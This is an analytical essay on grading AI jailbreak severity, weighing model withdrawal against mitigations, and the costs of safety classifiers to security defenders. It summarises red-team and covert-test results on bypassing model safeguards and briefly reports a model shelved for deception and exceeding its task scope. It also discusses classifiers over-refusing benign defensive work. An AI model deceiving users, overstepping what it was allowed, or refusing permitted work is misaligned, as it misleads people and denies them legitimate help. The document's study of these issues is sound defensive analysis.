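They should also compare how much each model helps, not just whether it can do the task. According to Mitchell, a jailbreak can also count as severe under Anthropic's framework if it materially reduces the expertise, time or resources that a harmful task requires. A model that finds flaws more reliably than another saves an attacker time, even if both can find them. The zero in the table is probably right, but it isn't certain because Anthropic did not publish success rates for Amazon's tasks.

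In *Jailbreak Evaluation*, 0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks, scores them from 0 to 10 by how many models and vendors they affect, how many subjects they work on and how dangerous the output is. It tests some outputs automatically against lists of dangerous content and requires a result of at least 70% before it accepts a submission. A test like this is easier to repeat than a judgment about capability gain, and it doesn't require a developer to choose a baseline. But it detects whether dangerous content is present, not whether the attacker could have found it elsewhere.

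### Can anyone add these scores together?

The points on each axis are ordinal, meaning that they rank jailbreaks without measuring how far apart they are. A 4 for capability gain is worse than a 3, but nobody has shown that the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 1 to 2, or that a point of capability gain matters as much as a point of discoverability. Adding the points treats them all as equal.

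Two very different jailbreaks can both total 4 points and so get the same provisional level. One might score 4 for capability gain and 0 on the other axes, which means it produces work at the level of a leading expert, but only on one vulnerability, with great effort and in secret. Another might score 1 for capability gain and 3 across the other axes, which means it helps a little with a few simple attacks. Most security teams would want to hear about the expert-level one first.

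Adding points is more defensible than this example suggests, because Anthropic describes its levels as logarithmic "in spirit". If each point on any axis multiplied the danger by the same factor, say three, a jailbreak with a total of *s* points would have a danger proportional to 3<sup>*s*</sup>. Adding points would then amount to multiplying how much a jailbreak helps by how widely, easily and often attackers can use it. Multiplying is reasonable, because a technique that works on ten times as many targets can do roughly ten times the damage.

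This reading also explains why the scale needs a special rule for zero. A jailbreak that gives no help at all shouldn't count as dangerous, however broad or easy to use it is, and multiplying the axes would give that result because anything times zero is zero. If the scores are added instead, a zero for capability gain leaves the points from the other axes in place, so Anthropic has to stop the scoring separately.

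The argument works only if the points are equal in size, and Anthropic has given no evidence that they are. Experts could test this by ranking a few dozen past jailbreaks from most to least dangerous without seeing the scores. If the total scores put the jailbreaks in a very different order, the axes would need weights.

The current version of CVSS sorts combinations of ratings into ordered groups instead of simply adding them up, as CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ4* shows. One set of groups covers damage beyond the vulnerable system. A flaw goes into the top group if it could affect human safety, the middle group if it could seriously damage another system, and the bottom group otherwise. No number of lesser ratings can put a flaw in the top group. A jailbreak scale could treat capability gain similarly, so that expert-level help always led to a severity level of at least high. The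 floor rule allows reviewers to reach the same result but doesn't require it.

### Lessons from scoring software flaws

Anthropic modelled its scale on CVSS, which for about two decades has given companies, researchers and governments a common way to discuss the severity of software flaws. A Resilient Cyber article argues that jailbreaks need something similar because developers will never eliminate them all and must decide which to deal with first. But the article mostly warns about how people used CVSS.

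Many organisations, including the US federal government, have set deadlines for fixing flaws mainly by the CVSS base score, which describes how bad a flaw could be in principle. The score leaves out whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and whether an attacker can reach the affected system. Research cited in the article found that choosing what to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced CVSS-based deadlines with a system that uses such factors to produce a decision rather than a number.

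CVSS scores can be adjusted for circumstances. The official specification, FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, includes a group of threat ratings that change over time. A flaw's score falls if there has been no exploitation and no proof of concept is publicly available. But people seldom went beyond the base score. Resilient Cyber predicts the same for jailbreaks, with most organisations not doing the extra work of adapting a published score to their own situation.

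Another system, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, it covers the same risk as CVSS-based strategies with an eighth of the repair work. None of the four CJS axes records whether anyone has used a jailbreak in an attack. Discoverability is a rough substitute, since attackers can't use a technique they don't know, but they may ignore many well-known techniques.

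An AI developer can fill this gap more easily than most software companies, which can't see attacks on their customers' computers. Anthropic could search Fable 5's stored traffic for a reported technique. A search for "fix this code" would return requests from an enormous number of honest programmers, but a search for an unusual prompt would work better. If it showed that forty accounts had already used the prompt to write malware, that would matter more than a point or two on any severity axis.

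Resilient Cyber would also consider what a jailbroken model is connected to. A customer-service chatbot can do less damage than a model that controls a company's servers, even if the same prompt jailbreaks both. These connections matter when an outsider tricks a company's own AI system, but they matter less for the misuse that worried officials in June, where the attacker is the user and chooses which tools to connect.

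### The Frontier Model Forum's version

The idea has since spread beyond Anthropic and its partners. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, a Tom's Hardware analysis of 10 November, covers a CVSS-style rating system proposed by the Frontier Model Forum. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble Anthropic's criteria of capability gain, breadth and ease of weaponization.

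The Forum could give the scale wider backing. In testimony to a congressional subcommittee in June, its executive director, Meserole (2026), listed six member companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They make most of the leading American models, but membership alone doesn't commit a company to scoring its jailbreaks in public. The list did not include SpaceXAI or Moonshot AI, whose Kimi K2.7 was part of the baseline for Amazon's finding.

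Moving the scale to the Forum does little to make it independent. Meserole describes the Forum as an industry-supported non-profit, so the companies whose models are graded would also support the body that grades them. Resilient Cyber compares this with letting software vendors maintain their own vulnerability scores, and would prefer an existing security organisation to run the scale. Its first choice is OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks, which is developing a broader AI Vulnerability Scoring System. The article's author is a founding member of that project, so has an interest in its success. The other founding members include people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, but also from NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency.

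Who applies the scale may matter more than who owns it. With a common scale, developers and outside testers could at least see where they disagree. If a testing group such as FAR.AI scored a jailbreak 3 for capability gain and the developer scored it 0, they could test the weaker models together to find out who was right.

### Does any level call for withdrawal?

Anthropic's draft doesn't specify a response for any level, so a company could score a jailbreak as CJS-4, leave the model online and still be following the scale. Anthropic meant the levels to help developers and governments discuss risk in consistent terms, and the history of CVSS is a good reason not to have a score automatically trigger an order.

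A rating of CJS-0, the lowest on the scale, comes closest to settling whether a jailbreak justifies withdrawing a model. If the rating is correct, attackers can do the same with tools they already have, so taking the model offline because of that jailbreak wouldn't stop them. The government might still have other reasons to restrict the model, such as concern about foreign users, but it would have to defend those reasons separately.

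A high level alone doesn't settle whether to withdraw a model. A developer might be able to block one CJS-4 jailbreak within an hour and find no sign that anyone has used it, while criminals are already using another that will take months to fix. The argument for withdrawal is far stronger in the second case, even though the level is the same. The lack of a near-term fix is one of Anthropic's reasons for raising a level, but CJS-4 is the highest level, so a jailbreak already there can't be raised further.

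The severity level also leaves out what defenders would lose if the model were withdrawn. A model might be dangerous when jailbroken and also be the tool that hospitals and banks rely on to patch their systems. Two models with equally severe jailbreaks could therefore deserve different treatment if defenders depend on one more than the other.

Developers' safety frameworks link a jailbreak more directly to a decision. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says that all the forum's members have published a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Each framework sets capability thresholds, and a model that crosses one needs extra safeguards if it "could enable serious harm without them". If a jailbreak reliably defeats those safeguards, the public can use a model that the developer's own framework would not have allowed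 to be released in that state.

A technique that reliably gave Fable 5 users the exploit-writing skill that separates Mythos 5 from Opus 4.8 would score high for capability gain, and Anthropic would have to explain why the model should stay online while it worked on a fix. Anthropic could justify keeping the model online if the fix was quick or if monitoring could catch misuse in the meantime. Amazon's demonstration, which Haiku 4.5 could reproduce, did not require such an explanation.

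Any decision to withdraw a model on these grounds would also need a review date. Once other widely available models can do what the jailbreak unlocked, the capability gain falls to zero, as it did for Log4Shell, and the jailbreak drops to CJS-0 even if nobody has fixed it.

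## Would it be workable to withdraw every model with a known jailbreak?

A government could skip the scoring and withdraw any model with a known jailbreak until the developer fixed it. Anthropic thought the June order came close to such a rule, and warned in its 12 June statement that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt" the release of new frontier models (the most capable ones).

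Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Every developer's safeguards have narrow jailbreaks, and no developer currently knows how to prevent them all.
2. Once a model is on sale, somebody soon finds one.
3. Under the rule, the government withdraws a model when it learns of a narrow jailbreak.
4. So hardly any new frontier model could stay on sale, and developers would have little reason to release one.

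Anthropic stated as fact that every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks, but said only that it suspected perfect resistance to jailbreaks isn't currently possible. It did not discuss how soon people find these jailbreaks. The argument depends on this, because a government can't act on a jailbreak that nobody has reported.

### Does every model have a jailbreak?

Outside testers largely agree with Anthropic. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk that predates Fable 5, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute described two years of work with most of the leading labs. Davies's team had found a universal jailbreak in every frontier model it tested, though better safeguards had made jailbreaks much harder to find.

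The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, reached a similar result with less specialised attackers. Its investigators covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for *Artificial Intelligence*, a report released on 18 November 2026. They got past the safeguards on all four and obtained plans for attacking the electrical grid or building an explosive (Gliha and Freeman, *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, 2026). Each platform took under 12 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). A person might be able to make a feasible plan without AI, so the tests are stronger evidence that the safeguards have gaps than that the gaps are dangerous.

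The newest models are vulnerable too. Gray Swan, the testing company that ran Anthropic's public contest, held another contest with 24 models from 16 to 27 November, and attackers broke every one. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, they succeeded in 0.3% of attempts on the hardest model to break, GPT-6.1 Terra, and in 11.4% on the easiest, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Gray Swan also runs its own jailbreak attempts on models as they come out. The table gives the chance that a single attempt gets help with a weapon.

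| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 1.4% chance each time would have about an even chance of succeeding within 50 tries. Real attempts resemble each other and tend to fail together, and the developer may ban the account first, so an even chance probably takes more than 50 tries. But if the attacker can keep opening accounts, success depends more on persistence than on skill.

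MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, tried eleven well-known attacks on eight models. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without the attacks to 18.65% with them. However, three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack, possibly because they detected the form of a jailbreak and refused whatever it contained. Since these well-known attacks don't work on every model, the claim that every model has a known jailbreak is defensible only if it includes attacks devised for a specific model.

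A developer could also get closer to zero jailbreaks by making the model refuse more, so a rule against all jailbreaks would reward a model that refused everything. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, avoided rewarding such a model in the index it describes in *Toward a safer future* (2026) by scoring 56 models both on refusing harmful requests and on answering similar harmless ones.

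### How much easier some models are to break

In July, Adam Gleave's non-profit FAR.AI compared how hard it is to jailbreak four companies' best models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built 1,500 attacks from 67 mostly public components. They combined the components at random for 1,000 of the attacks, and an experienced red-teamer chose the combinations for the other 500.

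They aimed the attacks at 360 harmful requests, split equally among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so they first tried each attack on a small sample and dropped those that failed. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one of the five fields.

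| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The $14,000 estimate comes from FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which also puts the cost for Grok 4.5 in cyber alone at $24. All the estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what an attacker would pay.

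The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. When the researchers checked their automated graders against human judgments of 600 answers, the graders missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the failures.

The zeros should be read with caution because FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers, which tend to work best on well-defended models. Gleave says in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. FAR.AI also tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, after Anthropic had added the classifier for Amazon's technique. That classifier is unlikely to explain the whole result, since FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for the older Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 either.

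A zero also doesn't mean a model has no narrow jailbreaks. FAR.AI chose requests with little or no innocent use, so it included nothing like "fix this code." A model could pass this test and still have the weakness Amazon found.

In May, FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. The model refused every harmful request the testers made directly, but three simple attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026, *Security Stress Test*). The attacks took between 15 minutes and two and a half hours of work. The quickest was a jailbreak that somebody had posted on social media for the previous DeepSeek model, and it worked unchanged.

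Anthropic is right that jailbreaks are widespread, but a rule based only on whether a model has one would treat Fable 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro alike.

### What the developers did about it

FAR.AI sent the leading companies an unredacted copy of the leaderboard report before publishing it, so that they could correct errors and improve their safeguards. Neither the report nor the summary mentions a fix or a withdrawal. Grok 4.5 succeeded Grok 4.3, which FAR.AI had tested two weeks earlier. The ten universal jailbreaks for biology found in Grok 4.3 by expert attacks were gone, but Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as its predecessor, or more, in each of the other four fields.

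DeepSeek apparently left a public jailbreak unfixed from one model to the next. In August, *Capability is closing the open-closed gap*, from the security company F5, still quoted the price of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's hosted service. Bot Mutiny reports that after GAO's covert tests, company officials generally said they would keep improving safety.

Fable 5 is the only model in these tests known to have gone offline after a jailbreak report, yet it was one of the two that FAR.AI couldn't break. The order didn't reflect how easy each model was to jailbreak, though an official could defend the difference in treatment by saying that a bypass of Fable 5 exposes more dangerous skills.

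### Would new releases really stop?

Fable 5 was online for three days and then offline for about eighteen. If every jailbreak led to an outage of that length, and somebody found a new one three days after each return, customers could use the model one day in seven, and few businesses would build on it. In practice, developers would probably get faster at fixing jailbreaks, and new ones would take longer to find. "Essentially halt" is therefore a little strong, but the rule would make a frontier model a very unreliable product.

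The rule would also discourage people from looking for jailbreaks. A model that nobody tests has no known jailbreaks, so a company could keep its model on sale by turning testers away or making them keep their findings secret. Anthropic had testers attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours. Under this rule, that work would mostly have created reasons to withdraw the model.

Officials can answer Anthropic's argument by saying that they never adopted a rule of withdrawing every model with a known jailbreak. Lutnick's order covered only two models. Officials reportedly demanded guardrails that nobody could bypass, which would have amounted to the same rule, but they apparently dropped that demand within days. Anthropic's argument is a good objection to the rule, but it doesn't show that the government was wrong about this jailbreak.

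The argument also assumes that a halt would be bad. Someone who thinks no company should sell such models until the safeguards hold could accept every step of the argument and welcome its conclusion. To answer that person, Anthropic would have to show that a halt does more harm than it prevents.

### A strict rule for the strongest models only

The best reply to Anthropic is that the rule needn't apply to every model. A jailbreak matters more when the model behind the safeguards is more capable, so a government could tolerate jailbreaks in ordinary models and apply the rule only to the one or two most capable. Most releases would go ahead, but Fable 5, which has the abilities of Mythos 5 behind its safeguards, would be subject to the rule.

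Research on jailbroken models supports this reply. Earlier jailbreaks often made a model's answers worse, a loss that researchers call the jailbreak tax. But Timm and colleagues cite recent work showing that the tax disappears as models become more capable, so it may not limit the help an attacker gets from a strong model. Struppek and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding when jailbroken.

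Still, a strict rule of this kind would apply to whichever model was currently best, the one defenders most want. It would also weaken a developer's reason to build good safeguards, since even very good ones have narrow jailbreaks. The list of strongest models would need constant updating. F5 reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came third on a general index of model ability in the summer, behind models including Fable 5. Moonshot published the model's weights on 27 July, less than four weeks after Fable 5's return.

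More importantly, the reply is about the model's strength, while the danger depends on how much of that strength the jailbreak releases. Amazon's researchers got a demonstration out of Fable 5 that Haiku 4.5 could also produce. That doesn't justify withdrawing a very strong model, because it doesn't show that the jailbreak reaches the skills that make the model more dangerous than weaker ones. A better rule would require withdrawing one of the strongest models only if the jailbreak reliably reaches skills that other available models lack. This rule would not halt the industry, and Amazon's finding, as publicly described, would not have triggered it.

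Officials might object that on 12 June they had no time to find out what the jailbreak made the model do. The model's strength is a reasonable substitute for that evidence for the first day or two, but a poor one once testers have had time to compare how other models respond to the same prompts.

### What the argument leaves open

Anthropic's argument is about narrow jailbreaks. In the same statement, the company predicts that people will eventually find universal ones, but it doesn't say whether a model should stay online when they do. A company can't dismiss a rule about universal jailbreaks just by pointing out how common narrow ones are.

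Whether this rule would work depends on how hard people search for jailbreaks. Going by FAR.AI's July results, the rule would have removed Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and left Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on sale. Customers could still have chosen between two frontier models, and the other two companies would have had a strong reason to copy defences that already exist. But if expert government testers can break every model, as Davies reported, a rule that counted their findings would remove all four.

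The government could instead set a minimum for how much effort jailbreaking a model must take. For example, it could withdraw a model if a standard set of attacks finds a universal jailbreak for less than $1,000. That threshold would separate the two pairs of models in FAR.AI's test. The government would have to treat published jailbreaks separately, because the next attacker can find them for free.

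Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary mitigations immediately for the most severe class of jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banking systems. This is its fastest response, and the company hasn't promised to take the model down even then.

The argument also doesn't make every narrow jailbreak tolerable. A narrow technique that works on only one program could do more damage than a universal jailbreak of a weak model if half the world's hospitals run that program. Anthropic wrote that it had received no report of a narrow jailbreak with a harmful result. That is a better defence of keeping Fable 5 online than the fact that other models have narrow jailbreaks too.

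### Weighing the harm against the loss

A withdrawal is worth it if it prevents more harm than it causes. The harm it prevents is not all the harm that attackers could do with the jailbreak, because some of them will switch to another model. The cost has two parts: the protection that defenders lose, and the value of everyone else's ordinary use. As a formula,

net benefit = *a* × (1 − *s*) × *d* − (*p* + *u*)

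where *a* is the number of attacks that people would carry out with the jailbreak, *s* is the share who would switch to another model, *d* is the average damage per attack, *p* is the protection lost and *u* is the ordinary use lost.

The table uses invented numbers to compare two cases of a ten-day withdrawal. In the left-hand case, other models can do nearly everything the jailbreak unlocks, while in the right-hand case almost nothing else can.

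| | Other models can do the same | Few other models can |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks with the jailbreak | 20 | 20 |
| Attackers who would switch | 18 | 2 |
| Harm prevented, at $2 million per attack | $4 million | $36 million |
| Protection lost | $2 million | $16 million |
| Ordinary use lost | $5 million | $5 million |
| Net benefit of withdrawal | −$3 million | +$15 million |

Defenders lose more in the right-hand case because they, like attackers, can't switch to another model. Any flaws that no other model finds stay unfixed for ten days, and some attackers will find them in other ways. Withdrawal is still better with these numbers, but it wouldn't be if defenders used the model more than attackers did.

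Officials were worried about rare disasters as well as ordinary break-ins. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that somebody uses the jailbreak to bring down a payment system, at a cost of $10 billion. This adds $10 million to the expected harm, which would seem enough to justify withdrawal in both cases if withdrawal removed the whole risk. But if nine attackers in ten would switch models, withdrawal removes only a tenth of that risk, or $1 million, and the left-hand case still comes out at −$2 million.

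On the first evening, officials may not know which case they are in. Suppose they think there is a one-in-three chance that it is the right-hand one. Withdrawing the model for the full ten days then has an expected benefit of $3 million. Withdrawing it for one day to find out which case they are in, and restoring it if other models can do the same, has an expected benefit of $4.8 million. Leaving it online during that day of testing, and withdrawing it only if necessary, has an expected benefit of $4.5 million. With these numbers, testing quickly matters much more than whether the model is online during the test.

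Once the developer blocks the technique, keeping the model offline prevents no further attacks of this kind, but it still deprives defenders and other users of the model every day.

Real figures would be much less certain, especially the number of attacks. But even rough ranges would show which assumption a decision depends on. In June, the decision depended on whether attackers could have switched.

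### Models that nobody can recall

A company that hosts a model keeps the weights on its servers, so it can switch off access for everyone, as Anthropic did. If a company publishes the weights, anyone can copy them and run the model on other machines. The company can take down the download page, but it can't delete the copies, and the licences often allow people to pass them on.

Safeguards on open-weight models are weaker for the same reason. Safety classifiers run alongside the model on the developer's servers, and somebody who downloads the weights can leave them out or train the model further until it stops refusing. Artificial Analysis therefore tests open-weight models on its own machines without safety classifiers, to imitate a motivated attacker.

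A fix doesn't reach downloaded copies either. DeepSeek also hosts V4-Pro itself, and could add a classifier there or shut the service down. That would stop anyone relying on DeepSeek's service, as FAR.AI's testers did, but anyone with the weights could keep using the same jailbreak indefinitely. Size limits who can run the largest models. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters and is far too big for a home computer, though a criminal group could rent suitable machines.

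Open-weight models often combine high ability with poor security. F5 ranked 31 models on both. Four of the top ten for ability were open-weight, and three of those four were in the bottom third for security. GLM-5.2, for example, came fourth for ability and 24th for security. F5 sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but FAR.AI's results for DeepSeek are consistent with F5's findings. Closed models can also be capable but insecure, and F5 says Grok 4.5 is.

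A rule to withdraw every model with a known jailbreak therefore couldn't remove some of the models that are easiest to jailbreak. If it applied only to hosted models, it would push attackers towards models with no monitoring. That is a strong reason not to withdraw a hosted model for something an open one can already do. It is a much weaker reason when the hosted model is far more capable, because withdrawing it would deny attackers the extra capability. A government that wants to prevent misuse of open-weight models has to act before the weights are released.

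### The model that OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. No one outside the company had yet been able to use the model. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the launch had been due in October, and people had expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help.

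OpenAI scrapped Astra 6.1 for reasons unrelated to jailbreaks. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) cites Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do to finish a task.

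A jailbreak needs a user who wants something forbidden, so a developer can reduce the danger by monitoring users and blocking some of them. That wouldn't help much with a model that deceives honest customers or accesses accounts without permission. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared releasing such a model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. A jailbreak is more like a thief getting past the car's lock. Carmakers recall cars for bad brakes, but not usually because a skilled thief can steal one.

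The timing also made OpenAI's decision much less disruptive. Nobody had built a product or a security process around GPT-6.1 Astra, and customers still had GPT-6 Astra. By 17 November, Gray Swan was publishing test results for the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Waiting still has a downside. Anthropic estimated in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that holding Fable 5 back until the company had made much more progress on safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months. But delaying a release, unlike withdrawing a deployed model, doesn't take away a tool that a hospital or bank is already using to find flaws in its systems.

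OpenAI's decision was as hard for outsiders to check as the government's. Baronchelli thought the company was right but noted that it had released too little information to show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision and wanted independent oversight of such choices. Jackson argued that a private company shouldn't be making them at all.

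## What can be done short of withdrawal, and what does it cost defenders?

The table lists six things a developer that learns of a jailbreak can do before taking the model offline, roughly from mildest to most drastic. The speeds are estimates, except for the roughly two weeks Anthropic took to retrain Fable 5's classifier.

| Response | How fast it works | What it stops | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
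| Watch for the technique | Hours, if the developer stores its traffic | Nothing directly, but it shows whether anyone is using the jailbreak | Customers who want nobody to store their data |
| Close abusive accounts | Minutes, once someone has spotted the abuse | Known abusers, until they open new accounts | Honest users whom the developer bans by mistake |
| Retrain a classifier | Days to weeks | The reported technique and close variations | Users with similar but harmless requests |
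| Send flagged requests to a weaker model | At once, if the system already exists | Use of the stronger model's extra skill | The same users, who get a weaker answer |
| Limit a capability to vetted users | Weeks or months to set up, then days or weeks per applicant | Use by strangers | Defenders who can't qualify or are still waiting |
| Suspend one feature | Minutes to hours | Every attack that needs the feature | Everyone who uses it |

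### Keeping customers' data for 30 days

A developer can search for past uses of a jailbreak only in traffic it has stored, which is one reason Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention rule with Fable 5. The research firm Forrester reports in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) that the rule overrode contracts some companies had negotiated, under which Anthropic stored none of their prompts or answers. The change applied to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even for customers who reached the models through another company's cloud, and nobody could opt out. Ordinary subscribers saw no change because Anthropic already kept their conversations for a time.

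Anthropic says it doesn't train models on the stored data, logs every time a person looks at it, and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases. Security teams still have reason to worry, because their prompts may contain their employer's source code and details of unfixed flaws, which an attacker would want to steal.

Forrester also notes that the 30-day limit on keeping customers' data is the same length as a period in the June executive order, and suggests that safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" are now closely linked. The match is weak evidence of a link, because the order's 30 days concern how early developers show a new model to the government, not how long they keep data.

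In September, Anthropic offered large customers a compromise, described in *Made with Fable 5.1*. Under its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the data stays in cloud storage that the customer controls, and the customer's own staff normally do any human review. This should work well against a rogue employee, but less well if the customer itself is the abuser. The system was not yet generally available in early December. In the meantime, eligible customers can use the Fable models with no data retention, so for these customers Anthropic has at least temporarily given up the stored record it insisted on in June.

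If monitoring finds an abuser, the developer can close the account within minutes. Bans work best on people who can't easily come back. Anthropic writes that companies that collect its models' answers to copy their abilities often use thousands of fake accounts, and an organised criminal group could do the same.

### The new classifier

Monitoring and bans would have done little to stop Amazon's technique, because honest programmers type the same words. The new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic wrote that the model's answers in the remaining cases may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. It did not say how many more harmless coding and debugging requests the classifier flags.

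Even a small increase in the false positive rate can affect a lot of people when attacks are rare. Suppose that users send Fable 5 ten million coding requests a day, and that 100 of them are attacks using the technique. Before the repair, all 100 succeed and the classifiers wrongly block 1% of harmless requests. The new classifier stops 99 of the attacks but raises the false positive rate to 1.5%, which blocks about 50,000 more harmless requests a day.

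In general,

extra harmless requests blocked per attack stopped = *f* × (1 − *p*) / (*r* × *p*)

where *f* is the rise in the false positive rate, *p* is the share of requests that are attacks and *r* is the share of attacks that the new classifier stops. The next table applies this to the example and to a second case in which attacks are a thousand times more common.

| | Rare attacks | Common attacks |
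|---|---|---|
| Requests per day | 10 million | 10 million |
| Attacks among them | 100 | 100,000 |
| Attacks stopped | 99 | 99,000 |
| Extra harmless requests blocked | 50,000 | 49,500 |
| Extra harmless requests blocked per attack stopped | 505 | 0.5 |

The classifier is equally accurate in both columns. If each block takes two minutes of a user's time, the 50,000 blocks in the left-hand column waste nearly 1,700 hours a day. That loss is reasonable if it stops 99 serious break-ins, but very large if it only stops 99 people from finding flaws that another model would have found for them.

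The average also doesn't show who gets blocked. If security teams send 100,000 of the ten million requests but get half of the extra blocks, the classifier newly blocks a quarter of their requests, compared with about one in 400 of everyone else's.

### Handing requests to a weaker model

When the new classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. The repair looks rather odd, because Opus 4.8 was one of the models that matched Fable 5 on Amazon's tasks. Someone who repeats Amazon's test and gets blocked may therefore get much the same answer from Opus 4.8, unless that model's own lighter safeguards prevent it.

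The fallback matters more when a flaw is too hard for Opus 4.8, because attackers and defenders then both lose Fable 5's extra skill. For easy bugs, which are most of a programmer's work, defenders lose less than they would from an outright refusal.

In June, however, some users got no fallback. In *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an unnamed tester ran Fable 5 through the command-line version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and received error messages instead of answers from Opus 4.8. The tester warned that one error could halt a whole job shared among several AI agents.

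### How often did Fable 5 block defenders?

The tester measured how often Fable 5 refused harmless multiple-choice questions from a standard academic test. It blocked 43 of 120, while Opus 4.8 answered them all. Nearly all the blocked questions were in biology, chemistry and medicine. Fable 5 blocked all 15 high-school biology questions, including one about natural selection in giraffes, but none of the 15 on computer security. Zero blocks in 15 questions is still consistent with a true block rate of up to about 18% for computer security. Answering exam questions is also very different from working on real code.

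The security company Endor Labs ran a test closer to real work. It gave 200 security-related coding tasks to Fable 5 and saw no refusals. But it found that the model had memorised the published fixes for some of the tasks, so at least part of the test involved repairing known flaws, which Anthropic's categories treat as benign.

Other defenders fared worse. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, reported that Fable 5 handed routine incident response, detection and forensics to Opus 4.8, according to *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, a round-up by Pixee, another security company. Anthropic lists incident response as a benign use, so these were false positives by its own standard. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM told followers that the model had balked at "reading a blog post", according to SC Media.

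These reports can all be true, because someone who asks for a bug fix may never mention security, while someone investigating a break-in can hardly avoid it. The reports all date from June, before the repair, so they describe the safeguards already in place and not what the new classifier added.

### Moussouris's criticism and Anthropic's reasons

Katie Moussouris had warned in June that a fix would hurt defenders. In July, she wrote in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that she was glad to have the models back, but that "routine coding and debugging is the daily work of defense". A classifier that interrupts this work slows down the people fixing flaws, while attackers keep using open-weight and foreign models. She expected that most organisations needing help would never qualify for Mythos.

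She also worried about other companies, because she believed every American developer was now under pressure to adopt oversensitive guardrails to avoid being the next to face special export controls. She named no company that had done so, but developers have an incentive to block too much, since annoying some customers is less serious than the risk that they could lose the right to sell their model.

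Moussouris compared the situation to the 1990s, when the US government treated strong encryption as a munition and browsers shipped with weak ciphers that attackers could exploit. The comparison is imperfect because weak ciphers left everybody exposed, whereas a programmer whom Fable 5 refuses to help can still use Opus 4.8 or another company's model. She wanted to remove only the guardrails most likely to obstruct defenders and use a lot of computing power.

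At launch, Anthropic called the safeguards "still stricter than would be ideal", SC Media reported. It accepted this mainly because strict safeguards let it offer the model's other abilities to everyone while it worked on more precise safeguards. Anthropic also argues that a wide safety margin limits the damage from jailbreaks. The stakes were higher in biology because Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could give a malicious user abilities they couldn't find anywhere else.

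These are good reasons for a wide margin in general, but they don't justify the June classifier very well, since Anthropic described the work it blocks as routine and defensive. A better justification is that the White House reportedly wanted reassurance about the guardrails before it would lift the controls. If the alternative was several more weeks without Fable 5, defenders were better off with a model that interrupted them too often.

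### What has changed since July

Anthropic has loosened its safeguards several times since the repair.

| Month | Model | Change |
|---|---|---|
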